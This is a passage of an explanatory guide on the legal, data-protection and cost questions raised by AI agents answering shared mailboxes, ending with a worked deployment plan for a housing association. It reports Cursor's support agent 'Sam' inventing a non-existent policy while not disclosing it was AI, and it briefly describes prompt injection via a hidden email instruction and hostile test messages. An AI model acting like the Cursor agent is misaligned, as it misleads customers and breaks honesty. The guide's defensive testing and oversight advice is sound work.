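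Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. This reasoning applies to a reply from accounts@ at least as well as to a chatbot's answer, because the reply comes from the organisation's own address and deals with one person's affairs. But an organisation that had tested its agent, sampled its replies and corrected known faults could argue in its defence that it took reasonable care. It is unclear from the decision how much care would be enough, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked.

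The ruling has little weight as precedent. It came from a small-claims tribunal that worked from written submissions, with Moffatt self-represented and an employee representing the airline. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to an academic mailing list, Low (2024) asked what those terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny against a consumer. Steve Hedley, another member of the list, considered the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. A dispute between two companies with clear terms could end differently.

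Higher courts still seem to have ruled rarely on companies' own AI replies, but two later decisions offer some guidance. Two weeks after Moffatt, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information website responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets, even though the website's operator argued that its software worked without human involvement. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer, partly because ChatGPT had carried warnings and the journalist who received the answer did not believe it. A similar warning under a reply from an organisation's accounts address would probably protect the organisation less, because a supplier who asks when it will be paid has nowhere else to check.

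### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025 an AI agent made a comparable mistake by email. Cursor, a program for writing code, was logging some users out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that the logouts were due to a new policy of one device per subscription. The company had no such policy, and the reply did not disclose that Sam was an AI. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some customers said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and said that the company would label AI replies in future.

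Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer more than the airline's policy allowed, while Cursor's agent told a customer that the company's rules were stricter than they were. An error like Cursor's is less likely to lead to a legal claim, because a customer who receives an unwelcome answer can leave instead. A team that judges its agent by the number of claims or complaints would miss many of these errors.

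### When an automated promise binds

If the AI agrees to a discount or a payment plan, the organisation may have made a contract. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody at the organisation knew about the terms.

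Under the Act, someone who makes an error while dealing with a company's program can sometimes undo it, if the program gave no chance to correct the error and the person acts promptly. The company has no matching right when its own program makes the mistake, and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, has published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can choose to enact. It expressly covers systems that behave unpredictably, as language models do. If the parties have agreed how to attribute automated actions, that agreement applies. Otherwise, the action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected result alone does not change this.

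Article 8 contains an exception. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions both hold:

- the organisation could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the organisation did not expect it.

Suppose the agent in accounts@ offers a customer 5% off for early payment when the firm's policy is 2%. The firm is probably bound, because the customer has no reason to suspect a mistake. If the agent offers 95% off, the customer should realise that something has gone wrong. A customer who hid an instruction in an email to obtain the discount clearly meets the second condition, because they know the firm didn't intend to offer it. The first condition is harder to meet, because a firm that knows prompt injection works might reasonably have expected such an attack. The firm could still argue fraud, but it would be safer if the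 agent had no power to offer discounts.

Businesses can agree by contract who is responsible for what an AI sends. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this, although the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of the May draft. A simpler clause could provide that no email from accounts@ changes a price or payment date until a named manager confirms it. Such a clause may not be enforceable against a consumer.

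Human approval makes little difference to whether a promise made by email binds the organisation. A customer can usually rely on a reply from the accounts@ address, whether a clerk approved it or the AI agent sent it alone.

### Duties to the people whose mail is read

Emails to a shared mailbox contain personal data about the sender and often about other people. Under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation is normally the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. The AI supplier is normally a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. If the supplier also uses the emails to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

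The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations are responsible for the data protection compliance of any agent they develop, deploy or integrate. It warns against defining purposes so broadly that they cover almost any task, and against connecting agents to databases they do not need. An organisation can check an agent's access against a purpose such as "tell suppliers when we will pay their invoices", whereas "help with finance mail" would justify almost any access. The ICO's concerns about access give least privilege some legal weight, since data protection law already limits processing to what the purpose requires.

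The ICO's *Next steps* warns against treating the report as guidance or as a statement of what the regulator expects. The ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and planned to consult in 2026 on updating its existing guidance. An organisation that deploys an agent now should therefore expect to revisit its assessment.

### When sorting mail becomes a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Most mailbox work falls outside it, but the same action can fall within it when its consequences are more serious.

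| What the agent does alone | Significant effect? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels an order query as routine | Unlikely | A short delay at most |
| Refuses a £15 refund | Probably not | Small loss, easy to challenge |
| Rejects an application sent to jobs@ | Yes | The GDPR's own examples include recruitment without human involvement |
| Refuses a tenant's request to pay rent arrears in instalments | Probably | The tenant may lose a home |
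| Archives an appeal until the deadline passes | Probably | The sender loses a right without anyone refusing it |

The last example is the easiest to overlook because nobody thinks of archiving as a decision.

A decision remains subject to Article 22 if staff approve it only as a formality. European regulators' guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result, not a "token gesture". In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's draft refusal could be the real decision if staff almost always send it unchanged. Given how many errors reviewers miss, an organisation would need evidence that its approvers open the records and sometimes reach a different result.

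The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, makes this test explicit. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. The UK restricts such decisions less than the EU, which allows them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The UK allows them on most legal grounds if the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, and much of the mail in an HR or clinic inbox contains such data.

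### Assessments, staff and records

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. An agent that reads the hr@ inbox would almost certainly need one, while an agent that answers questions about opening hours from public information might not. In that case, a page recording why would take little time to write and would help if the regulator asked. The organisation should also update its privacy notice, since people who write to enquiries@ may not expect an AI company to process their emails.

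Tracking how long each approver takes and how often they reject drafts can reveal rubber-stamping, but it also records each person's performance in detail. The organisation should tell staff what it records and why, and decide whether managers may use the figures in appraisals. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor performance.

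People can also ask for the data an organisation holds about them, which may include the agent's labels, unsent drafts and log entries. A customer could therefore see that the agent had labelled them a "difficult customer". Public bodies may have to release similar material under freedom of information law. Fixed, neutral categories would avoid some embarrassment, and a shorter retention period would leave fewer records to search. But the organisation must not delete records after someone has asked for them, or when it expects a legal dispute about them.

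A court can also override a supplier's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times wanted them as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order did not cover OpenAI's Enterprise customers, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. An organisation should still ask what its supplier would do if a court made a similar order about the organisation's email.

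### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A firm that buys a finished email agent is normally a deployer, but one that builds its own is also a provider, even if only its own staff use it. A firm that assembles an agent in a tool such as Copilot Studio may therefore be a provider.

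*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed some of its duties. The following dates come from the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law website, and from the unchanged parts of the original Act.

| Duty | Who carries it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in learning about AI | Provider and deployer | 2 February 2025, with lighter wording since 27 July 2026 |
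| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August |
| Meet the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 |

Under the amended training duty, organisations must take measures but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A session on how the agent typically fails would be a sensible minimum for approvers.

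The duty that most affects an ordinary mailbox is to tell people they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that manage correspondence, which should disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. One of the Commission's examples is an email with an AI label at the top. A vague word such as "assistant" is not enough, nor is a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions, and a reply signed "Sam" would also fail. One clear notice is usually sufficient, but an agent that handles complaints or gives health advice will probably need to repeat it.

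A reply needs no label if a person has properly reviewed the AI's draft and sent it as the main point of contact. In the tiers described earlier, a reply that software holds for 15 minutes and then releases would need a label even if staff could have stopped it, because the possibility of review does not count as review. A reply that someone approved in four seconds might need one too. An organisation could avoid these borderline cases by labelling every reply the AI wrote, although some customers may then trust carefully checked replies less.

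The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. According to emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run* (2026), fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The rules also cover providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, unless that use was incidental or unforeseeable. A British firm whose own agent answers French customers should therefore assume that the rules apply.

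An agent that filters or ranks emailed job applications is high-risk, while one that tells suppliers when the firm will pay is not. From December 2027, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A system already in use before that date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

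### Dividing responsibility inside the organisation

None of these laws specifies which member of staff should deal with a wrong reply. The organisation should decide this before launch and give each person enough authority to carry out their responsibilities.

| Role | Answers for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | Whether the agent runs, what it may do alone and how many errors the organisation accepts | Power to stop it and a budget for enough reviewers |
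| Mailbox manager | Rotas, samples, unanswered mail and up-to-date templates | Power to return a type of mail to draft-only |
| Approver | Checking each draft against the records provided | Time, the relevant records and the right to reject |
| IT | Credentials that match the approved access scope, a working log and a working stop control | Power to refuse a broader grant and revoke access |
| Supplier | A product that works as described, the security of its own systems and notice of changes | A clear description of the task and prompt reports of faults |

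Suppose accounts@ promises a supplier payment on Friday, but the invoice is in dispute and the firm does not pay. The accountable owner should first make sure someone corrects the promise, because the supplier does not care which colleague was at fault. The owner can then trace the cause through the log. If nobody had recorded the dispute, the fault lies in the finance team's records. If the record showed the dispute but the approver's screen did not, whoever designed the screen has to fix it. The fault lies mainly with the approver only if they could see the dispute and sent the reply anyway.

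In a small firm, one person may hold several of these roles. If possible, the accountable owner should still be someone other than the main approver, because otherwise the person who decides how many drafts are manageable is also the one who falls behind when there are too many.

### What the supplier contract should settle

A supplier's standard terms may leave most of the risk with the customer. Software suppliers often cap their liability at a year's fees. If an agent costs £6,000 a year and a fault in it leads to a £20,000 loss, the organisation would bear at least £14,000 under such a cap. A small customer may be unable to negotiate a higher one, but it can take the cap into account when it decides what the agent may do. A contract for a mailbox agent should cover:

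- **Use of mail:** whether the supplier may train models on it, which subcontractors receive it and in which countries.
- **Deletion:** how long the supplier keeps mail, drafts and logs, including backups, and what happens if a court orders it to keep them.
- **Changes:** how much notice the customer gets before a model update, and whether it can test the new version or stay on the old one for a time.
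- **Incidents:** how quickly the supplier reports a leak or a serious fault.
- **Evidence:** which logs the customer can see and export when it investigates a wrong reply.
- **AI Act roles:** which party is the provider, and who adds the AI label.
- **Exit:** how the supplier deletes the data and gives up its access when the contract ends.

The incident clause needs a deadline in hours. The GDPR gives a controller 72 hours from when it becomes aware of a data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A processor only has to tell the controller "without undue delay", which could mean a day or a week.

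A supplier may sometimes be directly liable to the people its software affects. In July 2024 a US federal judge allowed job applicants to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling came early in the case and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. A supplier's liability does not protect the employer much, because applicants can usually sue the employer as well.

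### Whether the approver becomes the scapegoat

Critics of human approval argue that it gives the organisation someone to blame. The approver did not choose the system, set its workload or write the draft, but the log records the approver's name. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

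This has happened outside office work. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they did charge the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from becoming complacent.

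An email approver is unlikely to face anything similar. Employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, and the European Commission does not treat employees who follow their employer's instructions as separate deployers under the AI Act. Doctors and lawyers are an exception because their professional regulators can also hold them responsible for advice they approve.

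The objection is stronger inside the organisation, where a manager can discipline whoever clicked "approve". In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong drafts still lets six through each day. An organisation that knows this and keeps the same workload has accepted those six errors, so it would be unfair to blame the reviewer for each one. A fairer test is whether a careful colleague with the same screen and the same few minutes would probably have noticed the mistake. Planted errors can help apply this test. If most reviewers miss the same kind of error, the process needs to change.

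Approvers are still responsible for checking what they approve. If the organisation has allowed enough time for this, someone who approves 40 payment promises in two minutes without opening an invoice has not done the job. If the queue makes careful checking impossible, the approver should report it, and the mailbox manager should then slow the agent down or add reviewers.

The accountable owner can reduce later arguments by signing a short statement before launch. The statement would list the expected error rate, the number of minutes allowed for each draft and the checks an approver has to make. If an approver makes those checks and a wrong reply still goes out, the owner is responsible.

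## Whether the time saved survives the checking

An approver who opens the invoice record before approving a reply uses up some of the time that the AI's draft saved. Monitoring, audits and corrections use up more. Unless the AI also improves the replies, it is worth having only if it saves more time than all this work takes.

### Copilot in 66 firms

The best evidence on office email comes from *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers, mostly in the United States and Europe. Starting between September 2023 and April 2024, their employers gave some of them Microsoft 365 Copilot and withheld it from the rest. For up to 24 weeks, Microsoft's software recorded how both groups spent their time, so the results do not rely on anyone's estimate.

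In the second half of the experiment, people who used Copilot spent about two hours less on email each week. Over the whole period, people offered Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours a week, from a starting point of 11.7, and regular users saved 3.6. An organisation buying licences should plan on the 1.3 hours, because that average includes people who hardly used Copilot. The 3.6-hour estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time, because it attributes the whole difference between the groups to regular users.

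The recording method also affects the estimate, because it counted gaps of up to 15 minutes between opened emails as email time, which would include some other work. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft's earlier report on the experiment, counted only time spent reading email. By that measure, people with a licence saved 12 minutes a week, and those who used Copilot saved just over half an hour. Reading time leaves out writing, so the true saving probably lies between the two sets of figures.

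People answered about as many conversations as before, and about as quickly. Their meeting time and the number of documents they completed did not change either. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they do not know whether the replies were correct. Microsoft supplied the data and also sells Copilot.

The average worker opened about 158 emails a week but replied to fewer than 14 conversations. Much of the saving may therefore have come from skimming mail that needed no reply. Most messages to accounts@ need a reply, and someone has to check each reply.

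### Trials in the UK government

The UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports that users estimated they saved 26 minutes a day, but points out that the experiment had no comparison group. The department's own trial surveyed 1,716 users and a comparison group of 2,535 non-users, and estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, with 25 minutes for writing email. These figures are also self-reported. The users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and 77% were "extremely interested" in keeping their licences, which gave them a reason to report good results.

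The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small time savings but no robust evidence that they improved productivity, although it collected little data on that question. In diaries, staff estimated that Copilot saved 0.2 hours (12 minutes) on each email they wrote. When evaluators watched people write emails, those with Copilot took 7 minutes 30 seconds and those without took 7 minutes 43 seconds. Only 11 people took part in the observed sessions, which covered four kinds of task, so the 13-second difference is very uncertain, but it is still a reason to distrust the diaries. The emails written with Copilot scored higher for quality, at 4.7 out of 5 compared with 3.5.

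The department also counted as a loss any time spent on unused output or on tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. This cut the estimated saving on email summaries from 0.6 hours to 0.2. Any organisation running its own trial should do the same.

### Replies that someone has to check

Hospitals have timed clinicians answering patient messages, the work that most resembles approving drafts in a shared mailbox. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) used system logs to time 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians could start from an AI draft or a blank page.

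| How the clinician replied | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Kept at least a tenth of the draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Kept less than a tenth of the draft | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

These are medians, so the columns do not add up exactly. Clinicians who used the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading first, and the four-second difference in total time was not statistically significant. More than half of those who started from a draft discarded nearly all of it. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each row may have differed in difficulty.

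Other results are similar. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which access to drafts increased reading time and left reply time unchanged. In a pilot described in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, drafts saved support staff 23 seconds per reply but clinicians only three. A mailbox team may be more like the support staff. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, however, found that doctors took 55 seconds to edit an AI-drafted clinic note, compared with 81 seconds to write one. But a doctor writing up a consultation usually knows the facts already, whereas someone approving a payment date has to look it up.

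Staff may feel relief even when measurements show no time saved. In another pilot in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, AI drafts reduced exhaustion but not the time spent reading or writing. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, health workers estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes of documentation a day, yet their documentation burden was not significantly different from that of non-users. Less tiring work is a real benefit, but it does not give staff more time for other work.

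### Agents that answer customers

The closest recent evidence on agents comes from chat, not email. In the experiment Alibaba ran on its own service, Wang and colleagues compared chats that an AI agent began with similar chats handled entirely by people.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | Down 0.86 |
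| Software called in a worker for a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 0.52 |
| Software called in a worker because the customer was upset | 9% | 41% longer | Down 0.93 |

Workers had to take over 65% of the chats that Alibaba had classed as suitable for the agent, and those chats took longer than if a person had handled them from the start. Suitable chats were still 17% shorter on average because the agent finished the others so quickly. Across all chats, the average length fell by only 3.2%, since few were suitable for the agent. Chat length is an imperfect measure of labour because workers handled about three chats at once.

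An average time saving can also include staff who lose time. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied an AI assistant for Alibaba's human agents and divided the agents into five groups. With the assistant, one group responded about 12% faster and another about 9% slower.

### The break-even formula

A team can estimate its own saving on each message:

time saved = time to answer by hand − (time to review + share rewritten × time to rewrite)

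Suppose a reply takes four minutes by hand. Reviewing an AI draft takes one minute, and staff rewrite 20% of drafts at four minutes each. The average saving per message is 4 − (1 + 0.8), or 2.2 minutes. If the review takes three minutes, the saving falls to 0.2 minutes. On 300 messages a day, that reduces the total saving from 11 hours to one.

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, uses a similar formula that also includes the model's running time. OpenAI said in its announcement that models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts. Lijo works through the figures for GPT-5, an older model. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's version. If experts redid the 61% of drafts that were no better than their own work, the average time fell only to about 360 minutes. If every draft had been good, the time spent on review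 would still have limited the speedup to 3.6 times. A better model leaves fewer drafts to redo, but someone still has to read each one.

Whether a review takes one minute or three may depend simply on whether the reviewer looks anything up. Suppose the four minutes it takes to reply by hand consist of one minute reading the supplier's message, a minute and a half finding the invoice, and a minute and a half writing. A careful reviewer still has to read the message and find the invoice, then spends half a minute on the draft, which makes three minutes. A reviewer who finishes in one minute has probably not opened the invoice.

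Faster review therefore saves time partly by letting more errors through. With 15 wrong drafts a day, as in the earlier example, quick reviewers who catch a third would let ten through, and careful reviewers who catch 80% would let three through. If staff writing by hand would also make three errors a day, switching to quick review would save 660 minutes a day but add seven errors. Lijo divides the time saved by the number of extra errors to get a break-even point, here about 94 minutes per error. Quick review saves time overall if correcting a wrong reply takes less than that, as it usually would for a wrong acknowledgement, but a broken payment promise could easily take longer.

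Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those also given some guidance on prompting finished in 26 minutes instead of 38, but only 60% reached the right answer, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. The errors would cancel out the time saved if each wrong answer lost about 47 minutes.

The best way to ease this conflict is to make errors quicker to find. In Lijo's model, this lets fewer errors through and lowers the total cost, including later corrections. If the screen showed the right invoice beside the draft and cut the search to half a minute, careful review would take two minutes and save six hours a day. But the same screen would also help people who write emails themselves, so the organisation should not credit all six hours to the AI.

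### The costs usually left out

The formula covers only the time spent on each message. The next table adds other time spent on the same mailbox over a month of 21 working days. All the figures are invented, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

| Hours per month | One-minute review | Three-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from the formula | 231 | 21 |
| Correcting the extra wrong replies, at 30 minutes each | −74 | 0 |
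| Checking a sample of 300 sent replies | −10 | −10 |
| Handling alerts, reviewing access and training approvers | −10 | −10 |
| Set-up of 240 hours, spread over two years | −10 | −10 |
| One incident a year that takes 60 hours | −5 | −5 |
| Supplier's fee of £500, at £20 per staff hour | −25 | −25 |
| **Net saving** | **97** | **−39** |

With these costs included, the break-even cost of a wrong reply under quick review falls from 94 minutes to about 70. The table also leaves out the customer's time and any money lost. A £20,000 payment to a fraudster would cost as much as 1,000 staff hours, more than ten months of the net saving from quick review.

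Set-up can take longer than a buyer expects. At the Dutch hospital, a team revised each set of instructions three to six times and tested every version on at least 20 old messages. Six doctors then tried the system for three months before it went live.

Most of these costs hardly depend on how much mail arrives. With these costs and quick review, the mailbox would need to receive about 115 messages a day to break even.

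For the organisation to gain, staff must also be able to use the time saved. Eleven hours shared among ten people is just over an hour each, scattered through the day in gaps of a minute or two. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial, 89% of those who saved time said they spent it on other work. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used the time for a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but does not get more work done.

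### How each position reads the figures

Human approval for every message is the hardest option to defend. With careful review, the AI in this example adds 39 hours a month to the team's work and lets through as many errors as writing by hand, so the team would be better off without it. Supporters can argue that drafts may improve the quality of replies or make the work less tiring, and that a better screen would shorten the checks. They would need to show at least one of these benefits in their own mailbox.

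Supporters of least privilege would focus on the harm each error can do. If the agent cannot disclose bank details or write to strangers, the most harmful mistakes become much less likely, and quick review is easier to justify. But narrow access takes longer to set up. Doubling the set-up time would add ten hours a month to the table, and narrow access would not reduce the harm from a wrong payment date.

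Supporters of monitoring would stop reviewing routine mail and use action tiers to decide what still needs approval. Suppose 240 of the 300 messages are routine and contain five of the 15 wrong drafts. Sending those replies without approval saves 16 hours a day, and careful review of the other 60 saves another 12 minutes. Seven wrong replies go out, compared with ten when people quickly review everything, so this approach is faster and more accurate. But it depends on the agent handling most routine mail without help, and at Alibaba people had to take over most of the chats chosen for the agent.

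Those who would keep AI out of sensitive mailboxes can cite low message volume as well as the risk of harm. If hr@ receives 20 messages a day, even a perfect agent that needed no review would save only 28 hours a month, less than the 60 hours of fixed work in the table. Reviewing replies quickly would be a poor way to close the gap, because a wrong answer about a grievance could take days to put right.

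## A deployment plan for one mailbox, worked through

A mailbox that receives 300 messages a day is probably busy enough to justify considering an AI agent. Suppose a housing association in England receives that many at its enquiries@ address, which runs on Microsoft 365, and five staff answer them. About 180 are routine, 90 need judgement and 30 are sensitive. The association and its counts, timings and thresholds are invented, but the legal deadlines and the findings from named sources are real.

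In housing, a message that looks routine can start a legal deadline. Awaab's Law, named after a two-year-old who died in 2020 after prolonged exposure to mould, sets time limits for social landlords. The government's *Awaab's Law in the social rented sector* gives them 24 hours to investigate an emergency hazard and make the home safe. For other significant hazards, they have ten working days to investigate, then five to make the home safe. Since 30 November 2026, the limits have covered significant fire, electrical, excess cold and other hazards, as well as damp and mould. The housing charity Shelter notes that tenants do not have to report repairs in any specific way, so an email to enquiries@ can start a deadline.

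The landlord also has to be able to prove what it did. *Awaab's Law insight report* (Smith, 2026) describes the Housing Ombudsman's first decisions under the law. In 78% of the cases, the landlord could not show that it had met the applicable requirements. Poor records and a lack of case ownership contributed. All these disputes had reached the Ombudsman, so landlords in general probably do better.

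The association's plan has 11 steps:

| Step | Who does it | Document it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List current access and forwarding rules | IT lead | Access register |
| 2. State the purpose and name the accountable owner | Head of customer services | One-page purpose statement |
| 3. Remove work that needs no AI | Mailbox manager | List of changes and a new count of daily mail |
| 4. Complete the impact assessment | Accountable owner, advised by the data protection officer | Signed assessment |
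| 5. Test on 300 past messages offline | Mailbox manager and IT lead | Test report |
| 6. Grant access | IT lead | Record of each permission |
| 7. Set a rule for each action tier | Accountable owner | Settings table |
| 8. Set up logs, alerts and the stop control | IT lead | Results of a stop test |
| 9. Train approvers | Mailbox manager | Training record and checking standard |
| 10. Run draft-only | The five staff | Weekly error report |
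| 11. Decide on any wider autonomy | Accountable owner | Dated decision with the evidence for it |

### Before the AI reads any mail

The IT lead finds that nine people can open the mailbox, although only five answer its mail. One forwarding rule still copies repair requests to a contractor whose work ended last year, and a colleague has connected a personal AI tool. The IT lead removes the rule, the tool and the other four people's access. If these stayed in place, it would be hard to tell whether the new agent had caused a later data leak.

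The head of customer services becomes the accountable owner and writes the purpose in one sentence: "Answer general questions, tell tenants when a booked repair visit will take place, and pass everything else to the right colleague." This purpose requires the repairs diary but not tenants' files, so the ICO's warning about unneeded databases applies.

Of the 180 routine messages, 90 are about a repair visit, 60 are requests for a form or general information, and 30 are circulars and copied reports that nobody needs. The mailbox manager stops the circulars and reports, moves the forms to a more prominent web page and sets the repairs system to text tenants appointment reminders. Routine mail falls to 120 messages a day, 70 about repair visits and 50 general. The business case for the AI has to use this lower figure, because these changes removed the other 60 messages without it.

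The manager also reviews the reply templates. News On the Block's *What AI can and cannot do with a leaseholder inbox* (2026), written by an AI workflow consultant, warns that a machine will reproduce an out-of-date template. In one of IMDA's case studies, an agent gave inaccurate answers because its source documents included expired versions. The developers fixed this by recording each document's version and expiry date, so that the software used only current versions. The association does the same with its templates.

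The impact assessment comes before the offline test because the test already sends tenants' emails to the AI supplier. NAVEX, a compliance company, quotes the ICO as saying that organisations must consider their transparency obligations before they begin processing. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) recommends updating assessment templates to cover an agent's greater autonomy, its wider access, any human involvement and the sensitive facts it may infer. Sensitive facts are easy to miss in routine questions. For example, a tenant who asks for a repair visit after a dialysis appointment has revealed a health condition. The association therefore limits the agent to a fixed list of labels, none of which describes a person.

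### The test on 300 past messages

A random sample of 300 messages would include only about 30 sensitive ones. Even if the system recognised all 30, it could still miss up to 10% of sensitive messages in use, or three a day. The team therefore selects 120 sensitive messages, 100 routine ones and 80 that need judgement. It draws them from a whole year because reports of damp are more common in winter.

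A filter on the association's own server first holds any message containing words such as "mould", "gas", "solicitor" or "police", and staff answer those themselves. The model receives only the messages that pass the filter, as it would in live use.

Keywords alone are not enough, because the seriousness of a hazard depends on who lives in the home. MHCLG's *Awaab's Law* (2026), guidance from the housing ministry, gives three useful examples:

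- Mould throughout a home shared by two adults with no reported vulnerabilities is a significant hazard.
- Mould throughout a home where it has affected a child's asthma is an emergency.
- An isolated patch above a shower, in a household with no vulnerabilities, is outside the law.

The team writes 40 extra test messages based on the ministry's scenarios. One reads, "When is someone coming? My son's asthma is bad again." It looks like a question about an appointment, but it may report an emergency, and it does not contain the word "mould". The team adds "asthma" to the filter and tests other wordings to see whether the model recognises what the filter misses.

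Some landlords already use AI for this work. Scottish Housing News' *Red lines needed to ensure ‘inspiring’ housing AI innovations continue* reports that landlords at a November 2026 conference described models that successfully categorise damp and mould cases, and that speakers agreed people should remain in control. The association could test such a model later as a second check, but for now it sends every possible hazard to a person.

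The team also writes 20 hostile messages. Some follow a method from another IMDA case study, in which testers with restricted accounts asked increasingly indirect questions about data they were not allowed to see. Here, a tester writes as one tenant and tries to learn about a neighbour's repairs. The team runs every message three times because the model may respond differently each time. If the system fails, the team fixes the fault and repeats the test with new messages, since a system adjusted to pass the old ones may do no better on live mail.

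### Access, tiers and the stop control

A mail service run by the IT team passes the model one message at a time, and the model receives no mailbox credentials. The mail service can read and label mail only in enquiries@. A separate service can send mail only from enquiries@. The repairs lookup returns the status and booked date of a single job, and only if the sender's address matches the tenant's record.

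To assign the tiers, the owner asks what the consequences would be if the message were wrong, a question taken from News On the Block. If a mistake would require an apology and a corrected email, the AI may draft the reply. If it would involve a tribunal or money the association could not recover, staff write the reply themselves.

The agent never writes notices to leaseholders about major works, because a mistake in one can be expensive. Leaseholders own their flats but share the cost of these works. A landlord has to consult them if the works would cost any of them more than £250, and if it gets the notice wrong, it can recover only £250 from each. If 40 leaseholders each owed £1,000 for a new roof, a faulty notice would cost the association £30,000. At the November conference, Karen Doran of the Regulator of Social Housing said that landlords need "red lines" for AI, and this rule is one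 of the association's.

The audit log goes to storage that neither the model nor the two services can edit. Three events trigger an alert: a blocked action, a reply to an address outside the original thread, and more than 30 replies in an hour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. Here, two blocked actions within an hour automatically stop the agent. Both services also check a stop switch before every action, and any of the five staff can use it. If the approval screen fails, no reply goes out.

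### Draft-only running and the decision that follows

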